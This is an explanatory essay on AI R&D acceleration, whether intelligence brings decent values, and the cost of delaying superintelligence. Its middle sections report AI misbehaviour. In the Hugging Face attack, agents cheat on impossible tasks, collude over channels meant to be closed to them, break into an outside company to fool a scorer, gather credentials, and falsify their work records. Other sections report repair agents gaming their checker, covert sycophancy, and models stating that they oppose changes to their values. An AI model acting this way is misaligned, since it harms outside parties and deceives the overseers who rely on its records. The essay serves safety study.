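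The lag between closed and open-weight models shows how quickly everyone else catches up, because anyone with enough computers can run a model whose weights are published. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

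The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. If the same correction applied to Epoch's figure, the lag would be nearly eight months. Part of the difference may be an artefact, though, because testers often run open models through outside companies whose services can make them perform worse.

A rival that copies a model also needs chips to run it. Peter Wildeford, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power with their models as members of the public do. That is a rough guess, but a large difference would let a company run far more research in parallel than someone who had downloaded an equally good model. Epoch reports that capital spending by the companies with the largest data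 centres has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. Computing power is therefore concentrated in a few companies rather than one project.

Revenue could concentrate AI progress further. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If both rates lasted another year, Anthropic's revenue would roughly triple relative to OpenAI's, and it could buy more chips. Tenfold growth cannot last long, but it could let a company pull ahead while selling its products openly, a case that Hanson's argument about secret projects does not cover.

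A more serious weakness of all the rankings is that they cover only models that outsiders can test. In autumn 2026 Anthropic had three internal models better than any the public had seen, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their training dates as July, August to September, and September to October. Other companies also have unreleased models, so this does not show that Anthropic was far ahead of them. But a seven-week lead among public models is weak evidence of how the laboratories' internal models ranked.

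### When growth feeds itself

The other claim, that AI will speed up its own development, depends on how much a given amount of research improves software. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that if AIs took over AI research, these improvements might be large enough to overcome diminishing returns.

Let *r* be the number of times software capability doubles when the total research put into it doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling their software capability also doubles the research they do each month. Each doubling then comes sooner than the last if *r* is above 1, and takes longer if *r* is below 1. The exponent *p* in the earlier growth equation turns negative at this same threshold.

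Two cases show the difference, both starting with a doubling that takes 12 months.

- **When *r* is 2**, each doubling needs 2^(1/2) = 1.41 times as much research as the one before, but the AIs work twice as fast. The next doubling therefore takes 1.41/2, or 71%, as long. The doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months, so software becomes 32 times as capable in under three years.
- **When *r* is ½**, each doubling needs 2² = 4 times as much research, and the AIs still work only twice as fast. The doublings take 12, 24, 48, 96 and 192 months, so the same improvement takes 31 years.

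The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this does not follow, even if AIs have replaced every human researcher, when ideas become hard enough to find or research runs short of something else it needs.

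They divide the feedback into two parts. Better algorithms may directly make the next ones easier or harder to find, and they also produce more capable AIs, which help with the search. The strength of each link is its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% change in another causes. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on the rate of discovery) > 1

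For example, suppose the direct effect is 0.4 and a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.5%. If each 1% gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 1%, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9, and growth gradually slows. If it raises the rate by 1.4%, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.1, and growth accelerates.

Using existing data, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each additional point on Epoch's index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% to meet the condition. They estimated the actual gain since coding agents arrived at about 9% a point. Over ten points, that would make research about 2.4 times as productive, rather than the required four times or so. In September 2026 they therefore thought the feedback was still too weak, though getting stronger. They called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it relies on reports of how much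 AI helps engineers.

Estimates of *r* have similar problems. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds suggestive evidence that software research has increasing returns, but criticises the data as weak and the models as misspecified, and recommends targeted experiments. One reader preferred to study which real research tasks AIs still cannot do and why, since no value of *r* will produce an explosion if people still have to do an essential part of the work.

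### Measurements inside the laboratories

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of AI development AI itself performs, and in September 2026 Anthropic published new figures on its own research. The resulting index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, uses a six-level scale that Epoch devised. Anthropic's model Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

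The index has no standard method, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The share of work Claude leads also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude finished 26% of the work instantly and the rest took people as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude's help with other tasks could raise that figure, and the time people spend checking its work could lower it.

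In an earlier blog post, Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, and noted that others at METR disagreed with him. The gain is smaller if AIs write longer code to do the same job.

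OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its research priorities, and OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The same month, Naam judged in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that results on OpenAI's real research tasks were flat. This fits his earlier view that each gain in intelligence makes the next one harder.

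Two months later, the outside group METR reported the clearest sign of acceleration so far. After 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, it concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

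The acceleration is clearest in unreleased models. Anthropic estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up when it released its model Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could still have argued that Anthropic had made one sudden jump and then continued at its old pace.

METR's figure contradicts Anthropic's earlier position. Anthropic has a safety threshold that is met when AI helps it make two years of progress in one, and in August it said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought in *AI is dramatically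 accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had crossed it by November. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two good reasons METR gave for treating the twofold figure with caution: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. The first could reconcile METR's finding with Naam's, since AIs could improve quickly on checkable problems without becoming much better at open-ended research. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

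### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though it considers this number very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, the simplest reading is that without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. The respondents put little effort into their answers, and a person who writes code much faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

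Experiments are also the basis of a different explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power is fixed, or twice as much of both. Tadepalli argued that as AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them more computing power to test their ideas. When he included this extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration fell below half. METR's finding about training does not refute his argument, because companies use separate computing power for experiments.

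If he is right, Anthropic's progress still depends heavily on chips it has to buy. This is closer to Hanson's picture of a firm that relies on suppliers than to Yudkowsky's picture of an AI rewriting its own code. That dependence would also make *r* look higher than it is, because the condition for self-sustaining acceleration assumes a fixed stock of chips.

For AI progress to keep accelerating on its own, each improvement has to raise the speed of progress further without more chips or people. A doubled pace does not by itself show that this is happening, because AI could give researchers a single boost, after which progress would continue steadily at the new speed.

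In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) examined this loop one stage at a time. He found the evidence that better AIs supply more research labour much stronger than he had expected. He changed his mind only a little about whether extra labour helps when computing power is scarce. A doubled pace rules out the most severe shortages of computing power for experiments, but shortages could still become a problem later. He also thought research effort was producing somewhat more progress than before, partly because companies had found good ways to train models by trial and error. He now considers an intelligence explosion more likely, but "far from inevitable".

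METR saw no bottleneck that would halt progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident because its understanding had changed several times as it learned more.

### What a local explosion would look like

If one project were breaking away from the rest of the world, several of these measures should change together.

| Measure | If the whole industry accelerates | If one project breaks away |
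|---|---|---|
| Lead among public models | Changes hands often | One company keeps it, by a growing margin |
| Lag of open-weight models | Stays short | Grows steadily |
| Pace of progress inside companies | Rises in several of them | Rises in one and not in its rivals |
| Best unreleased models | Several companies have similar ones | One company's are far ahead |

The public rankings fit the middle column and so favour Hanson. The slightly longer lag of open-weight models points the other way, but a change of this size could have many causes. A project could also pull ahead in private without changing the public rankings if it stopped releasing its best models, so the last two rows matter most. They are also the hardest to fill in, because METR's assessment covered only Anthropic and doesn't show whether OpenAI and Google have sped up by a similar amount.

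Anthropic's reason for censoring the report gives some support to both men. The company wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details risked giving others a roadmap for going faster. If so, Anthropic's discoveries would work for its rivals as well, as Hanson would expect. But the company has some power to keep them secret, and Hanson's own theory allows a leader to pull further ahead under certain conditions, including secrecy.

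The acceleration itself is closer to what Yudkowsky predicted. He expected AI to start improving the process that produces it, and AI now seems to be doing so, although people still direct the research. Hanson can accept this, because he has long expected AI to bring much faster growth. His case would be much weaker if Anthropic's pace kept rising while its rivals' did not.

A constant lag also matters more when progress is faster, as it would be in Hanson's growth forecast. At double the speed, a four-month lag would equal eight months of progress at the old pace. Similarly, if a company spent three months testing a model for safety before releasing it, the field would have advanced in that time by as much as it used to in six months.

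An acceleration that many companies shared could still be dangerous. Rodriguez observes that each new model arrives sooner and leaves less time to check it before it helps build the next one. Competition may stop any single company from taking over, but it also gives every company a reason to shorten its tests. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. The blogger considers it unlikely, though possible, that people will lose control in 2027, and worries that some are overreacting to METR's report.

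## Do capable, well-raised AIs acquire decent values?

If each new AI model arrives sooner than the last, people have less time to find out what it values. This would be less worrying if decent values tended to come with intelligence, as Goertzel believes they do. In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he pointed out that mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms and also tend to show more compassion. Humans are more intelligent still, and he thinks this lets them feel compassion for a wider range of creatures. He saw a limited form of this link in language models. He had been less sure in 2010, when he wrote in the IEET post that the relation between intelligence and empathy was a subtle issue that nobody yet fully understood.

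Goertzel offered the link as evidence against the orthogonality thesis. But the thesis is only that intelligence can go with almost any goal, while his examples concern which combinations are likely. Few vets hate animals, though someone who did could still spend years training as one. Goertzel accepts that a brilliant mind could "in theory" have stupid values, so he and defenders of orthogonality can both be right.

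A tendency towards kindness may also be too weak to rely on. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 95% chance of being kind, independently of the others. The chance that 20 of them are all kind is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Whether one unkind AI among 20 would be a disaster depends on how well the other AIs and the law could restrain it. Prisco, commenting under Goertzel's essay, agreed that a good upbringing helps but said people could not be completely sure that a well-raised AGI, any more than a human child, would not become a psychopath. But a single human psychopath rarely has the power to endanger everyone.

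### Clever animals and kind animals

The claim that more intelligent species are kinder has many exceptions. Honeybees have tiny brains and die defending their colonies. Octopuses are among the cleverest invertebrates, but most live alone and many eat other octopuses. Crocodiles guard their nests and carry their hatchlings to water, while chimpanzees, which are far more intelligent, sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups. These exceptions suggest that an animal's way of life affects its kindness at least as much as its intelligence does, though they do not disprove a general tendency.

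Mammals feed their young on milk, so a mother that neglected her offspring would leave few descendants. A long, protected childhood also gives a young animal time to learn, which makes a large brain more useful. Care and intelligence may have evolved together in mammals because each made the other more valuable. An AI has no helpless young, and engineers can make it more intelligent without this process, so the link between care and intelligence in mammals is weak evidence about AIs.

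Human history only partly fits Goertzel's view. Over the past few centuries, many societies abolished slavery and passed laws against cruelty to animals. Human brains cannot have changed much in that time, so most of the improvement must have come from culture. This is partly encouraging, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But it is possible to understand compassion without having it, just as a con artist may understand a lonely person's feelings very well and use them to steal the person's savings.

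Goertzel also finds it promising that developers can influence how language models behave. Their influence shows that training can change a model's values, but not that intelligence improves them. If different training can give the same model good or bad values, that is close to what the orthogonality thesis predicts.

### What language models prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have anything that deserves to be called values. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out. They then looked for an average utility μ and a variance σ² for every outcome such that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* was

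Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If the average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is ½, the model should choose the higher-utility outcome about 84% of the time. A poor fit would mean the model's choices do not form a consistent ranking.

The fit improved as models got larger. A model choosing at random would contradict itself in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The largest models did this less than 1% of the time. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

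In these rankings, more capable models were generally more averse to gaining power by force, which supports Goertzel, though a few capable models were exceptions. But the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American ones, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues inferred these exchange rates from many separate choices, and noted that the same model might deny such a preference if asked directly. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their values, which would help preserve good values but could make bad ones harder to correct. The models expressed this preference, but the experiment did not show them resisting any change.

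Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found reason to doubt that such rankings motivate a model. After confirming that seven models had consistent preferences, they asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other language models compared the results without knowing which outcome the writer had been promised.

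Work for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since an instruction to try hard raised the winning rate to 76.8%. Developers may want a model that works equally well for every client, so this result does not prove that the models have no values. When Zhou and Ackerman attached plainly harmful outcomes to the work, its winning rate fell to 40.5% against work with no outcome attached. The models seemed to hold back from helping some bad causes, even though their detailed rankings of outcomes did not affect their effort.

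Salib and Goldstein, who proposed property rights for AIs, helped supervise *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 20 models chose between two tasks or questions and then started work on the one they chose. More capable models again had stronger and more consistent preferences. The models tended to choose questions from people in distress and questions where an answer could be especially helpful. They also avoided questions that might lead to harm.

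The models also avoided honesty when the truth would be unwelcome. A question with a high chance of an uncomfortable answer scored 310 points lower on the study's scale than an otherwise similar question, so a model would choose it over the other only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, and it could easily be mistaken for compassion. The models avoided tedious work too, although developers often reward them for doing it. Wang and colleagues concluded that many of the preferences they found had not been goals of training.

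Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, also describe preferences that Claude models reveal through their choices. Wang and colleagues point out that these results cover only one family of models and five features of a task, including its helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty. The results are therefore too narrow to show whether a model has good values overall.

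### Damage from narrow training, and repair

Emergent misalignment shows more clearly that values can change without much change in intelligence. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained models on computer code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This broad change did not appear when the training examples included a harmless reason for the flaws, such as a class on computer security.

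*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises the research that followed. Other researchers produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. It appeared in three families of models, and a very small adjustment to a model's weights could cause it. An affected model may still refuse a direct request for something harmful, so a test made up only of such requests could miss the problem. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that the effect's severity varied from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before the extra training could help predict where it would do badly.

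These results support part of what Goertzel says. A model's values seem to be connected, so teaching it one kind of bad behaviour can affect many others, and good behaviour might spread in the same way. But the results don't show that values are connected to intelligence. A small adjustment can make a model behave much worse while leaving nearly everything it has learned in place.

Developers may be able to repair many such faults. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten faults in smaller models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. Five agents worked on each fault, sharing their results. For each method they proposed, they could train a model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program measured how much of the gap between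 the original score and a perfect score the method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a score from 60% to 80% would therefore close half the gap. The program combined several tests with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall. It also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

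For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods. The agents found a better method for all seven faults the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because they could learn from about 150 attempts while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results.

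In a further trial, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a behavioural test covering the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. This supports the hope that each generation of AI can help correct the next. But the work is preliminary, two of its three authors were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and it covers only faults people already know how to measure.

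Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents cannot work on a fault nobody has noticed, because there is no test for it. Some faults may appear only when an AI works for several days, and studying those would take much longer than the half-hour experiments they ran. They warn that safety could therefore improve more slowly than ability. The agents, whose task was to make other AIs more honest, also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases they resubmitted the same model, hoping for a lucky score, but in a few they tried to disguise forbidden methods from the program that checked their work.

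### Motives in the Hugging Face attack

The most serious evidence about AI motives comes from the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to break in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and many discovered that they could message each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

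Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the answers to their tasks. They did not just submit these answers, because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and notice the cheating. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, but the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it.

METR had AI analysts examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive.

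| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they found | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These classifications, which METR did not have time to check closely, suggest that the agents were trying to pass a test, not to hurt Hugging Face or seize power for its own sake. Yet two-thirds of the agents also looked for computers or login details that might be useful later. This fits Omohundro's argument that greater ability helps with almost any goal. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post reprinted from the blog Planned Obsolescence similarly suggested that an AI trying very hard to finish a task may find it useful to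 hide information or influence the evaluator.

The agents generally knew they were exceeding their instructions. Many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task, and some asked whether attacking it was ethical. One agent refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using access it had no right to. METR found that ethical doubts very rarely changed what the agents did. Their training had evidently taught them to recognise the rule without giving them a strong enough reason to follow it.

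The agents were much more considerate towards one another. They shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group. METR noticed no free-riding. The agents cooperated, as Goertzel expects advanced AIs to do, but against the interests of a company outside their group. Concern for fellow AIs is therefore poor evidence that an AI will care about people. OpenAI had also trained the agents to work together in some situations, so their generosity may have come from that training.

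Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary with the same title as METR's report that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and mostly tried to deceive a machine. That is somewhat reassuring, but people at OpenAI would have relied on the same test results, so a successful trick would have misled them too.

Goertzel could object that nobody had raised these agents well. He has long criticised companies for training AIs to pursue narrow rewards. About 95% of the agents were copies of an experimental OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public but ran with some of the usual safeguards switched off for the test. But if the attack shows only that bad training produces bad behaviour, Goertzel cannot also use language models as evidence that intelligence brings compassion. He would need to say in advance what counts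 as a good upbringing, because otherwise he could dismiss every AI that misbehaves as badly raised.

### Is learning by building still affordable?

In 2010, Goertzel hoped to build early AGIs and study their ethics, and the Hugging Face attack provided the kind of knowledge he wanted. Investigators now have a detailed record, unavailable from theory alone, of how agents organise themselves, respond to an impossible task and reason about rules they intend to break. The agents were also weak enough for people to stop them.

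But OpenAI had already had a chance to learn. It says agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. On 26 June, agents gained control of an internal system that they were also using to exchange messages. Their heavy use of the system caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI then investigated, paused several tests and worked to fix the weakness that had given them control. It also moved to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the agents' messages. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and within a day agents were exchanging messages again. The attack on Hugging Face followed on 11 July. OpenAI had dealt with one weakness in its computers without addressing the agents' readiness to look for others.

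People also have to understand what they have observed. METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days, where they received about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The investigators could not read all of this themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found it made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

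Future records may be less trustworthy. Some of the agents learned to make a record show one action while they carried out another, and at least 96 records contained such false entries. The false entries METR found were obvious small tests. If later agents falsify records well, people may not learn from their misbehaviour. One of the investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

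Goertzel's plan also requires researchers to find out why an AI behaves badly. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs rewarded such behaviour and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, by which time the developer may have trained another model.

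Whether people can safely keep learning this way depends on how quickly they learn compared with how quickly the damage grows. Suppose each generation of AI could do ten times as much damage in an incident, and the lessons from the previous generation made incidents half as common. The expected damage would then rise fivefold with every generation, and would fall only if incidents became more than ten times rarer each time. Nobody has measured either rate. Automated repair could speed up the learning considerably, but only for faults that people recognise before an AI can do irreversible harm.

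## What does delay cost?

Finding out why one AI misbehaved before building the next takes time, and many transhumanists think people die because of the delay. In the 2010 post that IEET carried, Goertzel turned around the accusation that he was "committing the Holocaust". He said, half joking but making a serious argument, that people who avoid creating beneficial AGI because of speculative worries are "killing my grandma", since advanced AI would surely help cure diseases and extend life.

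At the January 2026 debate, Max More applied the same argument to everyone, since everyone is dying of ageing. According to Stellar Moments' summary, he demands that any calculation of existential risk include the harm of not building AI.

A government deciding whether to hold AI back should count the people who would die while it waited, even though "killing" is too strong a word for the delay. Delaying an uncertain cure does not kill people in the way that releasing a deadly machine does.

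### If future people count

Nick Bostrom, himself a transhumanist, had already considered a much larger loss from delay. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. Every second of delay in settling it would therefore lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

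Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk of extinction matters more than avoiding this loss, even though the loss seems to be an overwhelming reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years loses at most about 1% of the possible lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains at least as much. By this reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a billion. *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that writers who use Bostrom's phrase now usually mean the loss from failing to settle space, not from settling it late.

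His argument assumes that it is a loss if possible people never exist, and that an AI that destroyed humanity would leave nothing of comparable value behind. Prisco, who regards AIs as humanity's descendants, could reply that they might fill the stars with worthwhile lives of their own.

Waiting may also expose humanity to other dangers. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) compared the risk of launching AGI with the risks that build up in the meantime, and was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Suppose engineered diseases and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, and a successful AI would remove them. If the AI itself carries a 20% risk, a year's delay must lower that risk by about 0.08 percentage points to be worthwhile. This reduction is small, but it is 800,000 times as large as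 one in a billion.

Goertzel said that AGI could protect people from other technologies, so delaying it would leave them exposed for longer. Yudkowsky's half-serious "Moore's Law of Mad Science" gives this argument some support. It states that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. If so, waiting becomes more dangerous every year, though Yudkowsky would respond by controlling biotechnology as well as AI.

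### The calculation for people now alive

Goertzel's grandmother gains nothing from a galaxy settled after her death. Bostrom recognised this in 2003, when he wrote that someone concerned only with existing people would have to balance the risk that those people die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe kills everyone.

About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75%. Assume for now that a successful AI would promptly end nearly all of these deaths, that a failed one would kill everyone, and that developers would use any delay to make AI safer. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe today, *p*′ the risk after a year's delay, and *d* the share of people who die during that year. Launching now saves a fraction 1 − *p* of the population on average, and waiting saves (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*′). The two are equal when

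*p* − *p*′ = *d*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *d*)

If *p* is 20%, the delay breaks even when it lowers the risk by about 0.6 percentage points, to 19.4%. About 6.56 billion people then survive on average, with or without the delay. The delay saves lives overall only if the risk falls by more than this.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Fall in risk needed to justify a one-year delay |
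|---|---|
| Starting case, with a 20% risk | 0.6 points |
| The present risk is 1% | 0.75 points |
| The present risk is 95% | 0.04 points |
| AI would prevent only half of ordinary deaths | 0.3 points |
| A catastrophe would kill half of humanity | 1.4 points |
| Other dangers have a 0.1% chance of killing everyone each year, and AI would end them | 0.7 points |

Whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends heavily on the present risk from AI. If the risk is 1%, a year of safety work would have to remove three-quarters of it to justify the delay, but if the risk is 95%, removing one part in 2,500 is enough. If the risk is below 0.75%, a year's delay is not worthwhile even if it makes AI perfectly safe.

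Slow medical progress after AI arrives would not change the answer much. If researchers needed ten years to turn a superintelligence's ideas into treatments, delaying the superintelligence by a year would still delay the treatments by a year. Delay would matter less if people found the treatments without AGI, perhaps with the help of narrower AI.

Some people would lose far more by waiting than others. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying within a year, so waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers AI risk by 0.06 percentage points. For someone with a 10% chance of dying that year, it would have to lower the risk by nearly 9 points. Goertzel's grandmother and her grandchildren could therefore want AI at different times even if they agreed about every fact.

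The calculation also limits how long a halt is worthwhile. At the present death rate, 20% of the people now alive would die within about 29 years, or somewhat sooner because they are ageing. After that, even a perfectly safe AI would save fewer of them than launching today at a 20% risk. If the risk today were 95%, it would be worth waiting much longer for a safe AI, provided more than 5% of them were still alive when it arrived.

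### Bostrom's 2026 paper

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, took up the case of existing people in detail. He rejected the comparison of AI with Russian roulette and proposed one with risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. With it, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years or so. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

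(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. But the result depends heavily on AI ending ageing. If AI raised people's remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would fall to 33%.

Few people would accept a 97% chance of immediate death for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years. Bostrom notes that most people would also refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. In later models he therefore gives less weight to each additional year of a very long life. The first model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which the Singularity Institute had wanted.

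His timing model includes that option. The best wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the present risk and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ and *m*₁. If the bracketed expression is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a wait of 8.1 months when the present risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If safety work halves the risk each year, the wait is 2.6 years. If safety work makes no progress, launching at once is still best in the model even at a risk of 95%.

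The 8.1-month figure is too short. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5% a year to match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. But a constant rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the 62 million implied by the 170,000 a day he cites elsewhere. Most people now alive are young enough that their deaths will come much later. At the actual rate of about 0.75%, the same formula gives a wait of about 11 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 6%. The correct wait is a little shorter, because the death rate among these people will rise as they age.

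The results differ because the death rate determines how much a one-year delay must lower the risk to break even. With Bostrom's death rate, the risk must fall by about two percentage points. A year of safety work in this example lowers it from 20% to 18%, so the delay is barely worthwhile. With the actual death rate, a fall of only 0.6 points is enough.

Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with the research. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This resembles Goertzel's plan to learn by building. But a developer can pause only if the system has not already escaped the developer's control and no rival is about to launch one.

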